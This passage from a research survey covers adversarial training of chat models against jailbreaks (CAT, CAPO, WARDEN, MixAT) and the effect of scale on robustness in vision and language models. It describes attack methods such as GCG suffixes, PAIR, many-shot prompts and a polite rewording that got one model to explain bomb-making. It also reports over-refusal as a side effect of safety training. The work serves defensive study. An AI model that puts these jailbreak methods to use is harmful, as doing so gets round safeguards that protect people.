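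3. The model processes the perturbed prompt twice, once followed by the safe reply and once by the harmful one. This gives the first two terms of the loss.
4. The model processes the ordinary conversations, which gives the third term.
5. The trainer adds the terms, with a weight of 0.5 on each of the first two and 1 on the third, and updates the weights. Xhonneux and colleagues updated only the added LoRA weights.

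The budget ε is expressed as a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. It was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and somewhat larger for the other models.

The attacker and defender in Xhonneux and colleagues' method optimise different quantities, unlike those in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The attack only makes one harmful reply more likely, which may not be the change that most increases the defender's loss. Xhonneux and colleagues leave for future work an attack that directly makes the safe reply less likely.

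The term log p(h | x + δ*) also has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the harmful reply has become very unlikely. In early experiments, this term dominated, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The team therefore set thresholds below which further reductions in the first two terms hardly count. They also tried the form that R2D2 uses, log(1 − p), which levels off on its own, but could not find settings that made a model both robust and useful.

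### How much computation embeddings save

Ten attack steps on embeddings take 20 passes through the model, while five GCG steps take 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per weight update for their method and 1,568 seconds for R2D2, both with Mistral on a single A100.

For a whole training run, they report at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. They assumed that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attack prompts each, or about 166 million passes. Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates with eight prompts each, or about 10 million passes. On that count, CAT uses about 44 times fewer passes than R2D2, and the team's second method, CAPO, uses about 19 times fewer. Embedding attacks take much less compute either way, but the reported figure may overstate the difference by more than ten times.

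CAPO does without ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training with the original model, whose probabilities are p₀:

g = log[ p(s | x + δ*) / p₀(s | x) ] − log[ p(h | x + δ*) / p₀(h | x) ]

Training minimises (g − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 the target for g is 2. At that target, the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one are e², or about 7.4, times the odds the original model gave without an attack. Overshooting the target increases the loss as much as falling short by the same amount, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

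### Results on chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
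| + CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| + CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| + CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| + CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| + CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% |
| + CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% |
| + CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
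| R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% |

GCG became much less successful against every model, although training never used a token attack. Ordinary fine-tuning does not explain this drop, because training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, lowering it for one model and raising it for the other.

PAIR was harder to stop. It still succeeded against Mistral in 77.5% of cases, and CAT did not change its success rate against Phi-3-Mini. Its success rate against R2D2 is uncertain because the paper gives 60% in its results table and 40% in its text, but both figures are well above the 10% for Zephyr with CAT.

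In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, one attack put 64 examples of compliant answers before the harmful question. It succeeded 17.5% of the time against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO, although they describe this model as completely robust to all the attacks they ran. CAT reduced the attack's success rate on Phi-3-Mini from 85% to zero.

In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with six models and six attacks. CAT lowered the attack success rate in 35 of the 36 model-attack combinations. PAIR's success rate against a later version of Mistral 7B fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, a far better result than the one above. But that model also became much worse at ordinary tasks. A judge model preferred its replies to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before training, but only 16%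 afterwards.

These results do not appear to come from gradient masking. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the attack drove its loss to zero on every trained model, as an unlimited attack should. This also means CAT does not protect against Schwinn and colleagues' unlimited embedding attack.

### Why unreal embeddings might help against real text

Image models are usually trained and tested on the same set of allowed changes, but the changes allowed in CAT training probably include none of the attacks used in testing. Vectors in many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular. If two token embeddings are perpendicular and have the same length, the distance between them is about 1.41 times that length. A perturbation budget of 0.05 times the length covers less than 4% of that distance. GCG also adds new tokens to a prompt, whereas CAT only shifts the existing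 ones. Any protection CAT gives against text attacks therefore has to come from generalisation.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that Gemma models with a higher loss under embedding attacks also had a higher loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This result is encouraging but rests on very little data, since the reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a correlation of this size with four data points.

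Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = w·xᵢ, followed by a new input x_q. The vector w differs between prompts, and the model must predict w·x_q. A matrix W turns each input into an embedding, and a single attention layer without the softmax makes the prediction.

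During training, the attacker may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead moves the last M inputs themselves, each by up to ρ, as a stand-in for an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant

The σ's are the singular values of W, the factors by which W stretches inputs in different directions. If the σ's are fixed, a larger ε in training makes the bound smaller. Training on perturbed embeddings can then protect against perturbed inputs, which is the effect the theory was meant to explain.

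A one-dimensional case shows how the protection arises. If W = 1, the inputs have variance 1 and N is large, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model reduces to

prediction ≈ (average of xᵢyᵢ) · x_q / (1 + ε²)

Without an attack, the average is close to w. If an attacker shifts it by 0.5, the prediction moves by 0.5·x_q when ε = 0, but by only 0.05·x_q when ε = 3. However, the correct part of the prediction shrinks by the same factor, so at ε = 3 the model predicts a tenth of the right answer even without an attack. In this example, the model becomes robust by relying less on its prompt, much as a chat model could become robust by refusing more often.

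### How far the theory reaches

In the theory, the attacker can move inputs continuously, while a real attacker has to choose tokens. This difference matters less than it seems, because a large enough test budget includes every single-token swap. If one-hot vectors represent the tokens, each swap moves the input a distance of √2, so a budget of ρ = √2 is enough. But the theorem assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, and one-hot vectors don't.

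Leaving out the softmax is a more serious simplification. Lovisotto and colleagues' patch attack relied on the softmax to draw a vision transformer's attention to the patch. Fu and Wang cite evidence that linear attention behaves like ordinary attention in some respects, but this does not show that the two fail in the same way under attack. The model also has only one layer, and because it predicts numbers, it has no equivalent of a forbidden output.

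The theorem also does not specify how W, which is learned during training, changes with ε. If a larger ε led to proportionally larger singular values, the fraction in the bound would stay the same and the protection would not improve.

Experiments have not yet tested the main prediction properly. Fu and Wang kept ε at 0.05 in all their tests on chat models. Xhonneux and colleagues varied it, but gave conflicting accounts of the results. In the main text, they report that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they describe the reverse. As ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from 14.9 to almost zero, which would make the attack easier, and general knowledge scores improved.

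Fu and Wang tested a different consequence of the theory. The bound is smaller when no singular value of the embedding matrix is very large or very small, so they added a penalty on the spread of these values. The table compares this method, ER-CAT, with plain CAT. The win rate is the share of ordinary requests on which the judge preferred the model's reply to the reference model's.

| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Win rate, untrained | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
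|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT kept Vicuna and Mistral more useful and made Llama 2 more robust, but Llama 3.1 lost another 16 points of win rate and gained almost no robustness to GCG. The new penalty may not be responsible for the improvements. Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. They found no clear trend when they varied the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0, and suggest that the optimiser cancels out much of the change. A run with the lower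 weight and no penalty would separate the two explanations.

### Short suffixes, mixed attacks and harder examples

Attackers choose the length of an adversarial suffix, and training on long suffixes takes a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025, also with linear transformers and in-context learning. According to the summary in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), training on suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes that are quadratically longer. If training on 10 tokens were enough against 100, training on 20 would be enough against about 400. Trainers could then save computation by using short attacks, though the theory uses the same simplified model as Fu and Wang's and covers only suffixes, not rewritten prompts.

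Dékány and colleagues introduced MixAT in 2025. It combines the two approaches by training on both altered text and perturbed embeddings, and takes about as long to run as CAT. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Zephyr, four attacks had an average success rate of 1.25% against the MixAT model and 7.5% against a CAT model that the researchers had trained themselves. GCG succeeded in none of 40 cases against the MixAT model and in 22.5% of cases against the CAT model. On Llama 3 8B, however, GCG succeeded against MixAT 12.5% of the time, slightly more often than against the original model (10%).

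Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, changes how training combines the losses instead of changing the attack. CAT averages the loss over all the harmful prompts in a batch, so a few prompts on which the model fails badly may have little influence. WARDEN trains the model against an adversary that can also shift weight towards the harder prompts, as long as the weighting stays close to uniform. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

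Finding the worst weighting directly would be awkward, but it has a simple equivalent. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on n prompts, WARDEN minimises

λρ + τ · log( (e^(L₁/τ) + … + e^(Lₙ/τ)) / n ), with τ = λ + κ

Here ρ limits how far the weighting may move, κ is a small constant for numerical stability, and λ is either learned or recomputed at each step. In effect, prompt i gets a weight proportional to e^(Lᵢ/τ). If three prompts have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 29% of the weight with τ = 10, which is close to an equal share. With τ = 1, it gets 71%.

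The table shows some of the results, averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Each cell gives the figure without WARDEN, then with it.

| Model and training | Treatment of λ | Average attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAT | Recomputed | 10.0% → 5.8% | 100% → 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
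| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, MixAT | Learned | 1.3% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | Recomputed | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |

WARDEN helped most where many attacks still succeeded after the original training, as with CAPO on Mistral. Zhang and colleagues name Llama 3 as the main case where extra robustness increased refusals, but Zephyr with CAPO did worse, refusing more than half of the harmless requests.

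WARDEN's smaller gains are hard to tell from chance. Zhang and colleagues tested two CAT versions of Llama 3, one downloaded and one they trained with the public code. GCG succeeded against the downloaded model in 2.5% of cases and against the other in 22.5%, a gap larger than most of WARDEN's improvements. They also did not test PAIR, the attack that CAT had resisted least well in 2024.

### Lost accuracy, gained accuracy and needless refusals

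Adversarial training on images lowers accuracy on clean images, by about ten points for the transformer that Bai and colleagues trained. But adversarial training improved the accuracy of text classifiers such as FreeLB's on ordinary text. A likely reason is that the perturbations were meant to make the classifiers less sensitive to details of the embeddings, rather than to make them withstand the strongest attack within a large budget.

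Adversarial training can also make chat models refuse requests that they should answer. R2D2 answered only 17 of the 40 harmless requests in a test by Xhonneux and colleagues, who wrote the requests in the same style as the harmful prompts used in training, which tend to be commands. The model had apparently learned to refuse requests for their grammatical form as well as for dangerous content. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same polite wording also got it to explain how to build a bomb.

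Standard benchmarks can miss a model's refusals of harmless questions. Testers usually run knowledge tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, but include it in safety tests. R2D2 scored 61.7% on MMLU without the template, slightly more than the original Zephyr at 60.3%. With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions. ARC, another common test, compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so it cannot detect refusals.

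CAT causes fewer refusals than R2D2, but the difference is smaller than the results on the 40 harmless requests suggest. Zephyr with CAT refused 217 of the same 5,700 questions, while the original model refused none. The CAT model's score of 99% on the harmless requests cannot be exact, since one request out of 40 is 2.5%. CAPO caused fewer refusals than CAT on the two models with results for both methods. Phi-3-Mini, for example, refused two questions with CAPO and 20 with CAT.

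Answer quality also fell. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores conversations out of ten, Zephyr's score dropped from 7.28 to 5.51 with CAT, and R2D2 scored 5.74. Mazeika and colleagues had reported a smaller loss for R2D2, 6.0 compared with 6.5, but they compared it with a different chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct. A success rate under attack therefore means little without a test of ordinary use in the same chat format.

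### Which parts of the vision recipe survive

| Part of the recipe | Image classifier | Chat model with CAT |
|---|---|---|
| What the training attack changes | Pixel values | Embeddings of the prompt |
| Limit on the change | Size of the change to each colour value | Length of the change to each token's embedding |
| Aim of the training attack | A higher loss on the correct label | A higher probability for one harmful reply |
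| What the model learns to produce | The correct label | A fixed refusal |
| Examples without an attack | Often none | About seven for every harmful prompt |
| Attacks in the test | Usually the same kind as in training | Token suffixes and rewritten prompts |

The central procedure of adversarial training carries over from vision models to language models almost unchanged. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works on embeddings as it does on pixels. Training has to include attacks on the current model, since neither Jain and colleagues' fixed prompts nor fine-tuning without perturbations protected models.

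A shortcut from image research also works for language models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with a single attack step as long as the whole perturbation budget, instead of ten small steps. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The gap between the two methods is only four requests, and the one-step model lost slightly more on general benchmarks. Still, one step appears to give most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation.

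The purpose of the defence has changed more than the procedure. Mazeika and colleagues distinguish training that makes a model smoother, so that small input changes have small effects, from training that restricts what a model can output. CAT does some of both, since it limits the perturbation as a smoothness method would but trains the model to withhold particular replies. The success of unlimited embedding attacks shows that the model can still produce those replies.

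The link between the training budget and the attacks a model will face does not carry over from vision to language models. No value of ε lets CAT cover every way to reword a request, and a larger budget may only produce more refusals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for WARDEN, since giving more weight to the hardest training prompts does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

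## How robustness changes with model size and compute in vision and language

Adversarial training makes image classifiers and language models more robust, but attackers still often succeed. One possible reason is that the models and training runs have been too small. Scaling studies test this by training many models with different amounts of computation and fitting a curve to the results. They usually measure computation in FLOPs, the number of basic arithmetic operations.

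### Slow growth on CIFAR-10

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the model size, the loss function, the number of attack steps and epochs, and whether training included a million synthetic images. They then sorted the runs into 19 ranges of training compute, took the best accuracy under AutoAttack in each range and fitted the curve

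accuracy = C · FLOPs^0.01

Ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise their best model's accuracy from 60.1% to 61.5%. The exponent is rounded to two decimal places, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The same increase in compute multiplies the estimated carbon emissions of training by about nine.

The curve describes only the training recipes in this study. Other groups had already reached 71% on the same benchmark in 2023, helped by up to 50 million synthetic images. Debenedetti and colleagues found that models trained with synthetic images gained more from extra compute than models trained without them. Implementation details could matter more than compute. One published recipe had a reported accuracy of 63.6%, but their version of it reached only 59.9%. On their curve, making up that difference without other changes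 would take several hundred times as much compute.

### A scaling law with model size and data

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size, the number of training images and the quality of those images. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted

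L = A / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

L is the test loss, which combines performance on attacked and unattacked images. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the data grow, and E remains even if N and D are both infinite.

They measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, which is zero when the statistics match perfectly. At an FID of zero, A is 6.69, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. E grows in proportion to (1 + FID)^0.16, so poor synthetic images leave a higher loss no matter how many are used in training.

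Under the law, model size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate if the images are good, so both should roughly triple when compute increases tenfold. By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training compute on a model with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than the larger model. With more compute, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that still led RobustBench in April 2026.

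### The predicted ceiling and human performance

The constant E implies a limit on accuracy. In these experiments, accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was close to a straight-line function of the loss:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

If L falls to 0.48, accuracy is about 90%, so a model with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images would still misclassify about one attacked image in ten. With one of the best generators in the study, E is 0.56 and the maximum accuracy is about 84%. A different formula fitted to the same experiments gives an E of 0.52 for perfect images, or a maximum accuracy of about 87%.

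These ceilings are extrapolated far beyond the available data. The record model needed a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, while Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would need about 10³⁰, which would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 3,000 years.

To find out why a ceiling might exist, they looked at the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the model. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

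The match between the two 90% figures could be a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack had targeted the model, not them. They apparently also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. But the invalid images expose a problem with the benchmark, because a perturbation budget of 8/255 can sometimes change the true label of a picture of 32 by 32 pixels.

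### Very large training runs on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) introduced the AdvXL family of models and beat earlier ImageNet records with a giant ViT. AdvXL training changes both the kind and the amount of data. The models undergo adversarial training first on a huge collection of captioned web images, then on labelled ImageNet images.

Malik tested how well robust encoders preserve the link between images and language. Malik added a learned linear map from each encoder's output to CLIP's, then attacked the combined model with PGD at 1/255 on classification tasks it was not trained for. Two AdvXL encoders remained accurate on a range of benchmarks, while four encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did noticeably worse.

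Malik concludes that training on captioned pictures is essential and that scale alone is not enough. But the four weaker encoders had seen far fewer pictures as well as no captions, so the test can't fully separate the effect of captions from that of scale. Doing so would require an encoder adversarially trained on a web-sized collection without captions. The AdvXL records show that robustness need not grow as slowly on every dataset as it does on CIFAR-10, but without a fitted trend they don't show how much each further increase in compute would add.

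### Larger language models are not always more robust

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) is the main scaling study for language. It covers ten Pythia models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The Pythia models are well suited to comparing sizes because they have nearly the same design and were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

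Most tasks were classification, where success is unambiguous and even the smallest model usually does well without an attack. The models had to detect spam, judge film reviews, pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations, compare two passwords, or decide which of two words was longer. The main attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) with a ten-token suffix. The attack success rate included only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

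Without adversarial training, larger language models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

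The trend was clearer for refusals of harmful requests, where each Qwen2.5 chat model was more robust than the smaller ones. Howe and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not. This explanation fits their other results, but they did not compare chat models with and without safety training.

Earlier evidence on size was also mixed. Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were somewhat harder to attack, but they tested only three sizes. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often works better as an attack on larger models. These attacks exploit a model's ability to learn from its prompt, so improving that ability can also help the attacker.

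### Adversarial training at different model sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round, they generated 200 new GCG examples against the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

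Larger language models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute because each round uses more. Where larger models started out more robust, their advantage persisted but did not grow. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it in image classifiers.

Model size mattered more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training on suffixes, large models also resisted adversarial tokens inserted 90% of the way through the text, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted such tokens at the start of the text. In one exception to the advantage of size, training on random suffixes gave small models some protection against GCG but hardly helped large ones.

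### How attack and defence costs grow together

More compute also makes attacks on language models stronger. Howe and colleagues described this with the relation

log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b

where p is the attack success rate, κ is the attacker's compute, and a and b are fitted constants. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, and ten times as much compute multiplies these odds by 10^a. If a were 0.5, for example, the odds would grow by a factor of about 3.2, which turns a success rate of 2% into about 6%, or 50% into about 76%. The attack success rate rose smoothly in this way both before and after adversarial training.

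Researchers calculated how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate on one input, and how this amount grows as the defender trains for longer. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double their compute each time the defender does. All the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who used ten times as much compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by a factor of only 3.2.

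At each fixed model size, then, the attacker gains if both sides increase their compute by the same factor. But the curves for larger models were more favourable to the defender, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues. That projection assumes the attacker keeps using the attack from training. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack or its position in the text changed. The comparison is also between the compute needed to attack one input and the compute for training, which the defender does once for all inputs, so it does not measure how much compute either side would use in total.

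Howe and colleagues acknowledge that making training examples with less compute could help the defender. Continuous adversarial training is one candidate. But if it only reduced the defender's compute by a constant factor, the line would shift without becoming steeper, and the attacker would still gain when both sides increased their compute by the same factor.

### More computation for each answer

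A language model can also use more compute after training by generating a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that this inference-time compute can reliably improve robustness. Randomised smoothing is a partial counterpart for image classifiers, but it uses the extra compute to take a vote over many runs rather than to reason about the input.

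*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that using more inference compute to do better on ordinary inputs did not necessarily improve results on adversarial ones. Its experiments were mostly on smaller models that take images and text. It proposes that the extra compute helps if training has already enabled the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar attacks. If so, inference compute supplements adversarial training but does not replace it.

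Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that more reasoning can also increase the risk when a model's reasoning is visible to others or when the model acts on its own. A longer chain of reasoning gives harmful content more places to appear, even if the final answer is safe. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* avoids this problem by using the extra compute on a longer prompt instead of a longer output.

### A comparison of seven chat models

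*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) compared seven open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received 250 prompts that used role play, hypothetical stories, fake system commands, encoded text or plain harmful requests. The study found no significant link between size and robustness (the rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, p = 0.12).

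A correlation of −0.64 means that the larger models tended to be more robust. With seven models, a correlation must be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a real trend. The models also came from five developers with different training methods. Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral 7B but only 29.2% of the time against Qwen2.5 7B, which is the same size.

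The result also depends on what counts as a success. Phi-4, which was also the largest of the seven models tested, labelled replies as harmful, partly harmful, refused or confused. Niloy and Rahaman counted the first two categories as successes. Together these made up 29.1% of all replies, but only 2.6% were fully harmful. If only the fully harmful replies count, the correlation calculated from the published rates changes from negative to about +0.3. With a simpler judge that searched for refusal phrases, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to be the most vulnerable model instead of Mistral 7B, partly because the judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes.

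Niloy and Rahaman have not yet checked the main judge against human labels, and a non-expert's initial review found much less harm than the judge did, so their comparison is weak evidence either way. The Pythia experiments are better suited to the question because the Pythia models share a design and training data.

### What a tenfold rise in compute buys

In the fit by Bartoldson and colleagues, a training run uses about 7,822 · N · D FLOPs. With the best combination of N and D for each compute budget, the loss above E is proportional to FLOPs^−0.117. Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss above E to 10^−0.117, or about 76%, of its previous value.

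With perfect synthetic images and 10²¹ FLOPs, the loss is 0.48 + 0.160 = 0.640, which corresponds to 77.8% accuracy. At 10²² FLOPs, the loss is 0.48 + 0.122 = 0.602, which corresponds to 80.6%. Another tenfold increase in compute would add only 2.2 points. The table compares these values with those from the other fits, and its second row uses the quality of the best image generator in the study.

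| Fit | What rises tenfold | What the gain is measured in | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, perfect synthetic images | Training compute | Accuracy under PGD | 77.8% → 80.6% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, best available images | Training compute | Accuracy under PGD | 73.3% → 75.7% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Training compute | Accuracy under AutoAttack | 60.1% → 61.5% |
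| Howe and colleagues | Adversarial training compute | Attacker's compute for 2% success | Less than tenfold |

The last row's results can't be converted to the measure used in the other rows, or vice versa. The image studies fix the attack and measure how often it fails, while the language study measures how much compute the attack needs to reach a fixed success rate. Running the attack for longer on images soon stops helping, so the attacker's compute would be a poor measure of robustness there. On text, the success rate keeps rising with compute, so a single accuracy figure mostly reflects how long the tester ran the attack.

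The adversarial training runs also differ greatly in compute. Howe and colleagues report large gains from adversarial training that used 0.001% of a model's pretraining compute. For the largest Pythia model, that is about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, several thousand times less than the record CIFAR-10 run. Image classifiers gained most from the first adversarial training they received, so language models may improve more slowly once their adversarial training uses similar amounts of compute.

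Vision and language nevertheless share some trends. Size is not a dependable defence without adversarial training in either field, since large image classifiers with ordinary training also fall to 0% accuracy under attacks with standard perturbation budgets. With adversarial training, more compute increases robustness in both fields. However, each further gain on images takes more compute than the last, and on text the compute an attacker needs grows more slowly than the compute a defender needs.

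The ceiling near 90% for vision models appears to come at least partly from attacks that change what a picture shows, making the original label wrong. Invalid inputs do not set a similar limit on a chat model's robustness to jailbreaks, because harmful output is unwanted whatever the prompt.

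## What repeated testing of defences has shown in the two fields

Measurements of robust accuracy or attack success are only as reliable as the attacks used to make them. Developers usually choose the attacks for testing their own defence, so the best evidence comes from other researchers' retests of published defences. The strongest retests use adaptive attacks, which the testers design against a specific defence.

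### Two retests of image defences

The nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* came from the ICLR 2018 conference and were presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a mathematical proof. Seven of them masked their gradients. Some included an operation with no useful derivative. Some randomly altered the image or the network, which made any single gradient unreliable. Others ran the image through a long loop of computation in which gradients vanished or exploded.

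The testers found a way around each kind of masking. If a preprocessing step g barely changes the image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can apply g as usual but treat its derivative as 1 when computing the gradient. The tokeniser shortcut against Chameleon is similar. Against random defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against defences that run long loops, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a variable that the loop leaves unchanged.

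These methods broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Without the adversarial training that some of them added, six kept 0% to 9% accuracy and the seventh kept 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255, and the retest found no reason to doubt its developers' claims.

Developers then began testing more of their new defences with adaptive attacks, from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

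Many defenders had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own defence. Others had chosen a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. One defence, k-Winners Take All, keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient poorly predicts the loss nearby. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

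The team picked defences that were examples of different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not estimate the failure rate of all defences. However, they chose the defences before they knew the results and reported every one. They also contacted the developers, and all but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

### A standard test for image classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that an automatic test could still expose many false claims. They traced failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to its fixed step size and its usual loss. Their version starts with steps twice as large as the perturbation budget. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from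 the best point found so far. They also proposed a new loss:

−(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two labels score 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or −1/3. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this loss. With the usual loss, the same multiplication makes the correct label's probability round to 1 and the gradient round to 0.

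Changing the loss made more difference than changing the step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under the best standard version of PGD was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.5% with the new one. Adding the automatic step size to the new loss lowered accuracy to 48.5%.

AutoAttack, which includes two versions of this improved PGD, needs no tuning. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two of the models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

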